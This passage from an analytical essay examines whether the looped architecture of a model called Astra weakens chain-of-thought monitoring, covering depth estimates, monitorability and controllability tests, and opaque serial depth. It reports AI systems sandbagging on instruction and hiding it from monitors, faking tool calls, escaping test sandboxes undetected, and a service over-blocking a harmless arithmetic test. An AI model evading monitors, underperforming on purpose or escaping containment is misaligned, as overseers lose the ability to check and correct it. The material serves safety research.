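If GPT-4 had 120 layers, the figure in an unconfirmed 2023 leak, Astra would apply between 60 and 240 blocks to each token. If GPT-4 kept GPT-3's 96 layers, the range would be 48 to 192. The table uses the leaked figure and lists five hypothetical designs that would make Pachocki's statement true.

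| Hypothetical design | Block applications per token | Relative to a GPT-4 with 120 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 distinct blocks, one pass | 110 | 0.9 times |
| 240 distinct blocks, one pass | 240 | 2 times |
| 60 blocks, four passes | 240 | 2 times |
| Huginn's layout with 59 passes | 240 | 2 times |
| 60 blocks, trained for up to 32 passes but set to three | 180, adjustable to 1,920 | 1.5 times, adjustable to 16 times |

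Raschka points out, as the second row does, that OpenAI could simply have used twice as many ordinary blocks. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops. The guess assumes that the looped stack is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. A stack half as deep would reach twice GPT-4's depth after four passes. The guess also assumes that most of the stack repeats. If only a few blocks do, as in Huginn, the number of loops could be far higher at the same total depth.

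The last row worried Greenblatt. He wrote that the statement would be consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He raised three questions that can't be answered from Pachocki's figure: whether OpenAI could run Astra at much greater depth with better results, perhaps after a little extra training; whether Astra was an unusually large jump in what a model can do without written reasoning; and whether the new architecture made it natural to increase depth greatly in the next training run.

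It is unclear whether he counted blocks or single operations, since "depth" can refer to either. The researcher Fabien Roger counts about 400 serial operations in one pass through GPT-3, or roughly four per block. The ratio to GPT-4 is the same in both units only if the two models' blocks have the same number of serial operations. A per-token figure would also miss hidden computation that continues from one token to the next, which some ways of sharing the cache between loops allow.

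Hashim infers from the figure that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could not do much in a single pass. That is fair for long problems, but a model can also get better at reasoning within a single pass, as Pachocki's third reason for the decline in monitorability implies. Astra could have the same depth as GPT-4 and still reason much better without text.

Researchers also disagree about how much doubling a model's depth would matter. The essay on Astra's architecture cites experiments with open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without a chain of thought. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The essay cautions that the experiments had several confounders and that repeated layers would probably help less than new ones. Joey Yudelson's estimate, also based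 on such tests, is more reassuring: a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors. The two estimates concern different abilities, and neither comes from a looped model of Astra's size.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that a limit of this size helps at all. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a bound on depth achieves much only if it is very low, and he calls one in the hundreds "a fake bound". Roger had proposed a much looser test, under which a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. GPT-3 would need 250 passes through all its layers to reach that limit. Irving's argument is about what a network of a given depth could compute in principle, and training may never find those computations, but the argument does make Roger's limit look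 too generous as a guarantee.

### Does looping hide a model's reasoning?

A looped transformer still produces a token after each set of passes, and it can write a chain of thought as other models do. Kahn is therefore wrong to describe it as a model whose only output in natural language is the final answer. Raschka explains that reusing layers adds computation in hidden states before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress written reasoning.

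A model that computes more per token may need fewer written steps, but Raschka argues that making a model larger has the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and few people think this makes Sol much harder to interpret. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol for the same accuracy, which Raschka sees as a sign that it is more capable, makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He adds that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from customers since o1, so any loss of written reasoning would mainly affect the developer's own monitoring.

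The comparison with Sol shows that looping is not special, but the trend could still be harmful, because a monitor has less to read when the chain of thought gets shorter, whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concedes that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Korbak attributes the decline to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* is skeptical of this explanation because the decline looks larger than the earlier trend would predict, but it accepts that Korbak believes what he says.

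There is little direct evidence on whether recurrence shortens written reasoning. Wang and colleagues' small model with latent feedback, a different kind of recurrence, wrote shorter solutions to math problems with equal or better accuracy. The effect disappeared after they trained the model to follow instructions. They also did not test whether a deeper ordinary model would shorten its solutions as much, and Raschka's argument depends on that comparison.

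### How many loops are worth running

Depth is easier to add to a looped model than to an ordinary one. Developers have to train an ordinary model at its final depth, which makes deeper models slower and more expensive to train. With a looped model, they can do most of the training with few passes and raise the number later. Huginn rarely ran 64 passes in training but could use them effectively afterwards.

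In the discussion below the essay, its author writes that looping makes extreme depth far more likely. The example is a model that performs 10,000 serial operations per token, which would take 2,400 block applications at GPT-3's rate of about four operations per block. An ordinary model would need 2,400 distinct blocks, 25 times as many as GPT-3, while a looped model could run 60 blocks 40 times.

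The Hugging Face attack suggests how a model might use the extra depth. The agents in that attack faked tool calls, which are records of commands sent to other software and the results. Greenblatt argues that agents capable of long hidden reasoning could have built an elaborate false account this way, leaving no trace of the plan in their chains of thought. According to the essay, twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough to devise a robust scheme of this kind, but 10 or 20 times might be.

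So far, however, the larger looped models have used few passes. The essay includes a survey of the literature, which its author had an AI model write and had mostly not checked against the papers. It lists these results:

- Small models with four distinct layers trained successfully with up to 12 passes, and their accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the effective depth.
- In another study, ordinary looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six passes and collapsed at nine, though a stabilized version trained with up to 12.
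- Huginn's average of 32 passes is the highest among models with billions of parameters.
- Loopie, a model from July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, uses two passes.

*SMELT*'s larger experiments also repeat blocks only once. If accuracy does grow with the logarithm of depth, developers have a reason to stop early, because each doubling of the passes would bring the same gain but add twice as many passes as the doubling before. Going from two passes to four, for example, would help as much as going from 16 to 32, but would add two passes instead of 16.

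This evidence counts against models with hundreds of loops in the near future, but it comes mostly from small models and from the costs of pretraining. A customer with a hard problem might pay for 32 passes if they helped, and Huginn's results on math and programming suggest they could. The essay's author has also argued that recurrent designs become more practical as developers devote a larger share of their compute to reinforcement learning. Testing a looped model at frontier scale with different numbers of passes would settle the matter, but only a few companies could do it.

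### The fear of a race

Several critics were more worried about others imitating Astra than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but called the risk of a slippery slope to many loops "super bad".

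OpenAI's staff feared that the alarm would start a race, because rivals who believed OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning might abandon it too. Carroll said a race that began from that false belief would be "incredibly stupid". He also expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because a given amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. That would give companies a reason of their own to stop adding loops, though a company under pressure from competitors might discover the problem too late.

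Achiam objected to the reporting because he thinks publishing frontier methods helps them spread, and to the norm behind the alarm because he thinks chain-of-thought legibility is too fragile to serve as a principle of AI safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that the eventual failure of a useful tool is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Shavit's argument is stronger for the next few years, but the fragility Achiam describes is a good reason to develop alternatives in the meantime.

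*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, another LessWrong post, compares two kinds of rule against neuralese. A categorical rule would ban any recurrence that does not pass through natural language. A threshold rule would limit the number of serial steps between written words, however those steps are arranged. According to the post, most technical experts prefer a threshold rule, because repeated layers are no harder to monitor than the same number of distinct layers.

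The author still prefers the categorical rule. The taboo on nuclear weapons covers even bombs weaker than the largest conventional ones, because once an army may use small nuclear weapons, there is no natural place to stop. A threshold also requires a number, and the author doubts that OpenAI or the safety community has ever agreed on one. OpenAI promises in the system card not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the card does not define the limit.

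A categorical ban on looping would be crude, since it would forbid running 32 blocks twice but permit a much deeper model with 240 distinct blocks. However, each developer would only have to disclose whether its model loops. Under a depth threshold, developers would have to disclose the model's absolute depth and, for a looped model, the maximum number of passes it can use. Pachocki's post gave none of this information.

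## Astra's tests: what behaviour shows about hidden reasoning

Pachocki's post left out Astra's layers and loops, but testers can still measure how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's launch system card reports many such tests, including some by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The tests measure how much a monitor can learn from Astra's chain of thought, how well Astra can control what it writes there, and how hard a problem it can solve with no written reasoning. Astra is harder to oversee than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three measures.

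These tests are more useful than a layer count in one respect, because they measure what the model has learned to do. Depth limits what a network could compute between written tokens, but training may leave much of that capacity unused. But it is much harder to infer the cause of a test result.

### How much the chain of thought reveals

Most of the monitorability tests come from a suite that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper. While Astra works on a task, another model acts as the monitor and has to answer a question about Astra's behavior. For the system card the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions are of three kinds:

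- Did a change to the task, such as an added hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, on a task with only a few workable routes?
- Does the output have a property that testers can check separately, such as code that cheats its tests?

The testers know the right answers, so they can count the monitor's errors. The score, in its simplest form, is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

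where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the runs in which a hint mattered and clears 90% of the runs in which it didn't scores 0.72. One that flags every run clears nothing and scores zero.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Anyone can now run these tests on an open model, but repeating them on Astra also requires its raw chain of thought, which OpenAI does not show to customers.

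Astra scored below Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Astra also left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often than Sol did. The gap in scores narrows as the chain of thought gets longer, and it largely closes in three test environments.

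It remains in two others, one of which tests whether a patient's opinion sways the model's answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to it. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

Whether the models are matched by reasoning length or by effort setting matters for the architecture question. Matching by length shows how revealing a thousand tokens of Astra's reasoning are next to a thousand of Sol's. If extra depth let Astra skip written steps, it would write less for the same task. Matching by length would hide most of that effect, but matching by effort would not. At medium effort, Astra wrote far less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. A looped model might well produce this pattern, but so might an ordinary model that is larger or better trained.

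Monitors with other information gave mixed results. One that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, while one that saw everything generally did worse. Some of these differences are weak evidence about the models. In one environment, the monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra because Astra concealed a violation less skillfully, although OpenAI found it no less intent on concealment. In another, most of the monitor's misses were disagreements with the grader about what had happened. AISI read Astra's raw reasoning and found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases, but still generally understandable.

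### Control over the written reasoning

A chain of thought is less trustworthy if the model can control what it writes there. CoT controllability measures this ability with harmless instructions. Testers take a problem from an existing benchmark and add a rule about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. The full suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 such tasks, and the score is the share in which the model obeys the rule. A low score is good for safety, because a model that can't keep to lowercase while it works on a problem may also be unable to keep a harmful plan out of its reasoning text.

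OpenAI presented results from this test in March 2026. Leading models did very badly, which the company called good news. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking.

Astra broke this pattern. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared ones of similar length to avoid favouring models that write briefly. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two tests probably gave different rates because they used different tasks and lengths, but Astra's rate was much higher than Sol's in both. AISI also found that Astra's control weakens considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

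OpenAI tested the danger more directly by instructing the models to misbehave. In one test, Astra and Sol both deliberately lowered their accuracy on a quiz about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also instructed them to avoid detection, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. Monitors performed much better when they had access to incriminating actions. In a simulation of sabotage against OpenAI's own systems, a monitor that had access to everything and was set to miss as little as possible caught almost every attempt.

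These results also show a weakness of behavioral tests, which depend on the model's cooperation in a way that counting its layers does not. In one experiment, Astra left less evidence in its chain of thought just because testers had told it about a monitor. In another, it lowered its monitorability on request. It could not raise its monitorability on request, which is reassuring because a dangerous model would have to do that to pass as easy to monitor. Tests of capability without a chain of thought are easier to distort in the dangerous direction, because a model can understate its ability just by answering badly.

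### Hard problems with nothing written down

With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that demand an immediate number and so leave no room to reason in the answer itself. AISI put a figure on this with problems from math competitions. The figure is a time horizon, the length of problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time. Researchers usually estimate a horizon by fitting a curve such as

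$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of solving a problem that takes a person $t$ minutes, $h$ is the horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. If $b$ were 1, Astra would solve about 76% of ten-minute problems and Sol about 26%.

AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. A remembered answer takes no reasoning but would count as up to half an hour of hidden work in the test. AISI also had limited testing time. It could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent and made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

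AISI's December report has similar results. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, the report puts Astra at about 40 minutes and the models tested earlier at no more than about six. These times are estimates of how long a strong competition student would need.

A problem that takes a student half an hour may not require a long chain of steps inside the network. The student may spend most of that time looking for the right approach, which a well-trained network might recognize at once.

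OpenAI also tested Astra on math problems too long for it to solve without writing, which needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Testers asked Astra to solve one in secret while it worked on a software task. A monitor that saw everything always detected the math, so OpenAI thinks Astra cannot hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary-looking text. This is good evidence that Astra still does its long reasoning in words. It does not show how long reasoning must be before Astra has to write it out, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that required writing.

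An independent benchmark called LatentMathBench is designed to measure long chains of steps more directly. A program generates a random list of assignments, such as a = 5, b = 2, a = a + b, b = a − b, and the model must reply with only the final value of one variable. A standard transformer that works through the list in order should run out of layers when the list is long, but a looped model whose passes share a KV cache could keep going.

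In the first version of the benchmark, Astra reached a 50% success rate on lists about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The benchmark's developer then noticed that Astra was using statistical shortcuts to predict the results of some long lists. Multiplication and integer division allow this because they produce some values more often than others. For example, 3 divided by 7 and 2 divided by 9 both give 0, so the exact results of earlier steps no longer matter.

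Two revised versions use only operations that can produce any value. One uses only swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, a bit-by-bit operation. All models did worse on these versions, and Astra's lead shrank to roughly threefold.

The comparison does not include Claude because Anthropic's service blocked the developer's attempts to run the original test on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The service returned a message about its ban on reverse engineering, although the test asked only for arithmetic. If the block was an automatic filter against copying, as the message suggests, it also prevented a measurement relevant to safety.

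Astra still fails when the lists get long enough. A model with an unlimited hidden route and the skill to use it could handle much longer lists, so the failure is weak evidence that Astra has no such route. But Astra might have one and not have learned to use it well in training.

A threefold lead doesn't require three times the depth either, because a network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of following the list in order. This way, 64 swaps take six rounds and 192 take eight. Addition mixed with XOR is harder to shorten like this, so the second revised version is the better test of step-by-step work.

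### How many extra layers would explain the jump?

The essay on Astra's architecture discussed earlier offers a rough rule from open-weight models: 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-CoT time horizon. AISI's September figures rose by a factor of 30.9 / 3.6, or 8.6. That is about 3.1 doublings, and

$$1.3^{\,\log_2 8.6} \approx 1.3^{\,3.1} \approx 2.3$$

so on this rule Astra would have about 2.3 times as many layers as Sol. The other measurements give different answers. The last row treats the number of steps on LatentMathBench as if it were a time horizon.

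| Measurement | Astra's lead | Layers needed, relative to the other model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, September | 8.6 times | 2.3 times |
| AISI, December | 6.7 times | 2.1 times |
| LatentMathBench, revised | About 3 times | 1.5 times |

The 2.3 figure might be a sign of a block stack that runs twice. Pachocki's range of half to twice GPT-4's depth would allow this. If Astra were at the top of that range, Sol would need about 0.9 times GPT-4's depth.

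But OpenAI has not published Sol's depth, and the two models could just as well have the same number of layers. The rule is also confounded because deeper open models tend to be larger and trained for longer, so some of the gain attributed to layers probably comes from their size and training. If repeated layers help less than new ones, a looped Astra would need more than 2.3 times the depth.

Training can also lengthen the horizon without adding layers. A model that learns to do in one block what used to take three benefits as much as if it had become deeper. The calculation therefore shows only that a modest increase in depth could account for the jump if nothing else had changed, and much else changed between Sol and Astra.

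The horizon also applies only to the settings AISI tested. If OpenAI can increase the number of passes, testers would need to know about that setting before they could ask for a test with more passes.

### Did the architecture cause the decline?

OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that the changes in control over the chain of thought are "not differentially due to any architectural changes". This statement does not cover Astra's shorter reasoning or its ability to solve problems without any.

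The card contains one piece of evidence for the statement, which is that Astra's control rose especially during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. Developers normally keep the architecture fixed during this stage, so training must have produced that part of the rise. The architecture could still affect how much training raises control, because a network that can work out an answer internally can use its text for whatever the instruction demands. The card also reports that the rise in control correlates with the rise in no-CoT capability, as one would expect if control partly depended on that capability.

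Sol and Astra differ in their training and perhaps in their design, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference in their results. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to change one at a time, for example by testing a model with Sol's design and Astra's training and another with Astra's design and Sol's training. If the first also obeyed the rules in about 61% of cases at the same length of text, that would strongly support OpenAI's claim. Smaller versions of all four models would be a reasonable substitute. The word "differentially" suggests that OpenAI made a comparison like this, but the system card doesn't show one.

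OpenAI returned to the question in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers. The study examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. It concludes that reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase control, which agrees with the system card. No-CoT reasoning, however, improves with better pretraining and "some architectural changes".

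OpenAI's own research therefore doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of models writing less, which is one of the two developments that make them harder to monitor. It may be the more important one for Astra, because it accounted for most of the loss of monitorability in the ordinary tests. In the study, OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

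The study measures pretraining quality by perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently have higher no-CoT capability, and adds that architectural improvements can raise that capability further.

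How far Astra departs from this trend depends on which models are used to fit it. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, OpenAI included Astra in its own fit. Including an outlier pulls the trend line toward it and makes it look less unusual. When the trend is fitted to the earlier models alone, Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark.

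If that figure is right, better pretraining as measured by perplexity does not explain the whole jump. Looping could explain the rest, but so could new kinds of training data, changes in reinforcement learning or contamination. The 6.6 figure is also less precise than it looks if only a few models determine the spread around the line.

Perplexity and architecture partly overlap as explanations. The *SMELT* experiments found that a looped design can reach the same loss with less training compute. A developer that switched to such a design and kept its training compute the same would get lower perplexity, and on a chart the improvement would look like better pretraining.

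The best available experiment on looping itself uses small open models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varies only the number of passes in two of ByteDance's Ouro models, so differences in training cannot affect the result. The researchers scored monitorability on eight tasks, using one monitor that read only the chain of thought and another that read all messages. Under two stress tests, changes in monitorability between four and eight passes did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of the chain of thought. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same number of tokens regardless of the number of passes.

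Astra's decline looks different, since it came mainly from writing less. This is slight evidence against the idea that extra passes alone shortened Astra's reasoning. But Ouro normally uses four passes, and the experiment changed that number without retraining the models. A model trained with extra passes from the start could learn to leave steps out.

### The trend at other developers

Other developers' models show similar changes in monitorability, which gives less reason to suspect something peculiar to Astra. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Cheng writes that nobody noticed at the time because the benchmark did not exist yet. High control therefore does not depend on anything unique to Astra. It could still depend on looping, because Google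 describes Gemini as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer without saying whether it loops.

AISI has looked for trends across the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as covering actions, outputs and any other available evidence, as well as written reasoning.

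In one test, AISI instructed models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT did so in 32%.

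The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so about 16 of every 100 runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI had also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

The report's result on control is more limited. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They were also explicitly told to leave the content out, and the report gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

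The trend makes it unlikely that Astra's architecture is the whole explanation, since models from several companies are changing in the same direction and all of them have better pretraining. But researchers can't tell from the trend how much the architecture added. To find out, they would need to know which of the tested models loop, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published this. AISI did not even disclose who developed DERWENT.

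## Opaque serial depth: a measurement that could replace full disclosure

Tests of Astra's behavior could not separate the effects of its architecture from those of its training, and OpenAI has not published the architecture. A developer in this position could keep its design secret and disclose only the model's opaque serial depth, which is how long a chain of computation the model can run before part of it has to appear as text. Three researchers at Google DeepMind formally defined the measure in March 2026, and in September Redwood Research asked developers to report it.

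### Counting steps instead of layers

The number of layers is a rough measure of depth, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers perform more sequential steps than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow a finer measure from complexity theory. They treat the network as a circuit, a diagram of gates that each perform one simple operation and pass the result on. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller one, or apply a function such as an exponential to a single number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path.

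Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{Length}(P)$$

Here $f$ is the function that the network computes, $C$ is a circuit that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The size of $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a lookup table of every possible input could make a long computation look shallow.

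A written answer corresponds to one large circuit with a copy of the network for each token. The researchers mark some points in this circuit as interpretable, normally the tokens of the prompt and the output. For each such point $u$, the function $f^u$ computes its value from other interpretable points, with nothing readable in between. Opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions:

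$$\max_{u}\;\text{Depth}(f^{u})$$

The KV cache does not lengthen the path in an ordinary transformer, because each block reads only the entries that the same block stored for earlier tokens.

The definition doesn't settle which points are interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Researchers can test whether a monitor that sees only the information at a given point can answer questions about what the model did. They can also look at how the model was trained. If training mainly pushed the content at that point to imitate human writing, people can probably understand it.

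Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is not practical, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The researchers start from the network's own operations and break up those with more than two inputs into two-input steps. For example, a sum of eight numbers takes three rounds of pairwise addition, and a sum of $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. They then count the steps along the longest path between interpretable points.

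### A small transformer, run once and looped

This example uses a toy transformer with four blocks, a width of 64, attention heads of width 16 and a feedforward layer that expands to 256 numbers. It has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and reads texts of 1,024 tokens. To keep the example short, it has no normalization steps or offsets. The table counts the steps in one block.

| Operation | Steps |
|---|---|
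| Compute queries, keys and values in parallel (sums of 64 products) | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Compare a query with a key (sum of 16 products) | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Scale the score | 1 |
| Softmax over 1,024 positions | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| Average the values over 1,024 positions | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Project back to full width | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Add the result to the residual stream | 1 |
| Expand to 256 numbers | 1 + 6 = 7 |
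| Replace negative values with zero | 1 |
| Return to 64 numbers | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Add the result to the residual stream | 1 |
| **One block** | **62** |

Looking up the token's embedding takes 10 steps, and computing the final scores takes 7. The opaque serial depth is therefore at most 4 × 62 + 17 = 265.

If the same four blocks run twice before each token, the bound becomes 8 × 62 + 17 = 513. A model with eight distinct blocks has the same bound, since the measure doesn't depend on whether blocks share weights. Text length affects the bound much less. Increasing it from 1,024 tokens to about a million adds 20 steps per block, which raises the single-pass bound from 265 to 345.

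### Figures for open models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, for the longest text each model supports. They calculated the bounds both by hand and with a program they have published.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
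| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes a few seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take several hours. Its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

The results for mixtures of experts are less clear. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a test model with about as many active parameters as Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers concluded that this design probably reduces depth. But the test model had only 28 layers, against 48 in Gemma 3 12B, and they evaluated it on much shorter texts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for Gemma 4, with a bound of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the dense model with 31 billion. The mixture-of-experts model has 30 layers, so its bound is about 700 steps per layer, three times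 the rate for Gemma 3 27B. The program may be counting the routing code inefficiently, so a high bound doesn't prove that a model is deep.

Recurrent designs differ from transformers by much more than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive formulas for how depth grows with the number of layers $L$, the width $D$ and the number of tokens $T$. The last column of the table applies these formulas to a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 65,536 tokens. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

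| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1,680 |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ | About 790,000 |
| Transformer with 10,000 unreadable thoughts | $10{,}000 \times L(\log T + \log D)$ | 16.8 million |
| Lasting memory of internal states | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | None |

A recurrent network transforms its state at every token, so its depth grows with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research count Kimi K3's linear attention layers as only a moderate increase in depth because a circuit can combine the layers' updates, but they still find the model somewhat concerning.

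### When early loops read what late loops wrote

A looped transformer's depth is easy to bound if each loop has its own cache entries. But the cache then grows with the number of loops, which *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes as impractical for many designs when memory is limited. Sharing entries between loops avoids this growth, but it can let information pass unseen from late loops back to early ones.

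The toy model with four blocks and two loops shows how. Suppose each block has one cache entry per token, and the second loop overwrites what the first loop stored. The path then runs as follows:

1. The first token goes through blocks 1 to 4 and starts its second loop.
2. Block 1 computes a new key and value from a state that has already been through four block applications, and stores them over the old ones.
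3. The second token starts its first loop. Its block 1 reads the stored entry and so receives the result of those four applications.
4. The second token adds this to its own state and continues through all eight of its block applications.

The longest path is now 12 block applications, although neither token went through more than eight. When the second token begins its own second loop, it stores a state with eight applications behind it, which the third token picks up at the bottom. After $n$ tokens the path has a length of

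$$8 + 4(n-1)$$

or 4,004 block applications for 1,000 tokens. The model still writes a token at every position, but the text could be filler while the real work continues in the cache.

With separate entries, the second token's first loop can read only what the first token's first loop stored, so the path never exceeds eight. Sharing entries doesn't lengthen the path either if late loops read what early loops stored, because information then never moves from a later loop to an earlier one.

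*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) tests a scheme of the risky kind on Huginn. With 16 cache entries, the 17th pass overwrites the entry of the first, the 18th that of the second, and so on. If Huginn runs 32 passes through its four shared blocks, each further token can lengthen the path by 16 passes, or 64 block applications. After 1,000 tokens, the path can reach about 64,000 block applications, compared with 132 if each pass has its own cache. The paper reports that even a limit of four entries did not lower Huginn's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

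Huginn's developers introduced cache sharing only after training, so that result does not show that the model reasons along this route. Pretraining with sharing would be slow, because each token's first pass would have to wait for the previous token's late passes, and fast training depends on processing all tokens at once. A model is more likely to learn to reason this way during reinforcement learning, where it writes one token at a time anyway and training would reward any use of the shared cache that improved its answers.

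The first version of Redwood Research's measure, from September 10, multiplied the depth of one loop by the number of loops and did not mention shared caches. The November version by Sheffield and colleagues adds that sharing a cache between different depths makes opaque serial depth grow linearly with the number of tokens.

### Feeding the final state into the next token

Other designs add opaque serial depth deliberately. Coconut, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, skips the written token during reasoning and feeds the network's final state directly into its first layer. Each step is a full pass that starts from the previous pass's output, so 1,000 steps give 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

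Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, writes a token at every step, but its opaque serial depth still grows in the same way. Xiong and colleagues' design also adds the previous token's final state to the new token's input.

Developers have good reasons to try this. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a model with feedback could carry several possible continuations forward, whereas an ordinary model has to commit to the token it samples. The paper cites a result on determining whether two points in a network are connected. A two-layer transformer that holds many search paths in one internal state needs as many steps as there are links on the shortest route between the network's two most distant points, while one that follows a single path needs quadratically more.

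The table compares these designs for the toy transformer after 1,000 tokens.

| Design | Longest opaque path in block applications | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Four blocks, one pass | 4 | 265 |
| Eight distinct blocks, one pass | 8 | 513 |
| Four blocks, two loops with separate caches | 8 | 513 |
| Four blocks, two loops with a shared cache | 4,004 | 248,265 |
| Four blocks, final state fed into the next token | 4,000 | About 248,000 |

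A modest-looking loop with a shared cache can thus have the same depth as a design built for latent reasoning.

These are limits on what the models could do, and training may teach them to do much less. Wang and colleagues introduced feedback only late in pretraining and used longer feedback chains for a small fraction of training. A model trained this way has had little practice with chains of thousands of steps, although the measure counts all those steps.

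### Redwood Research's version of the measure

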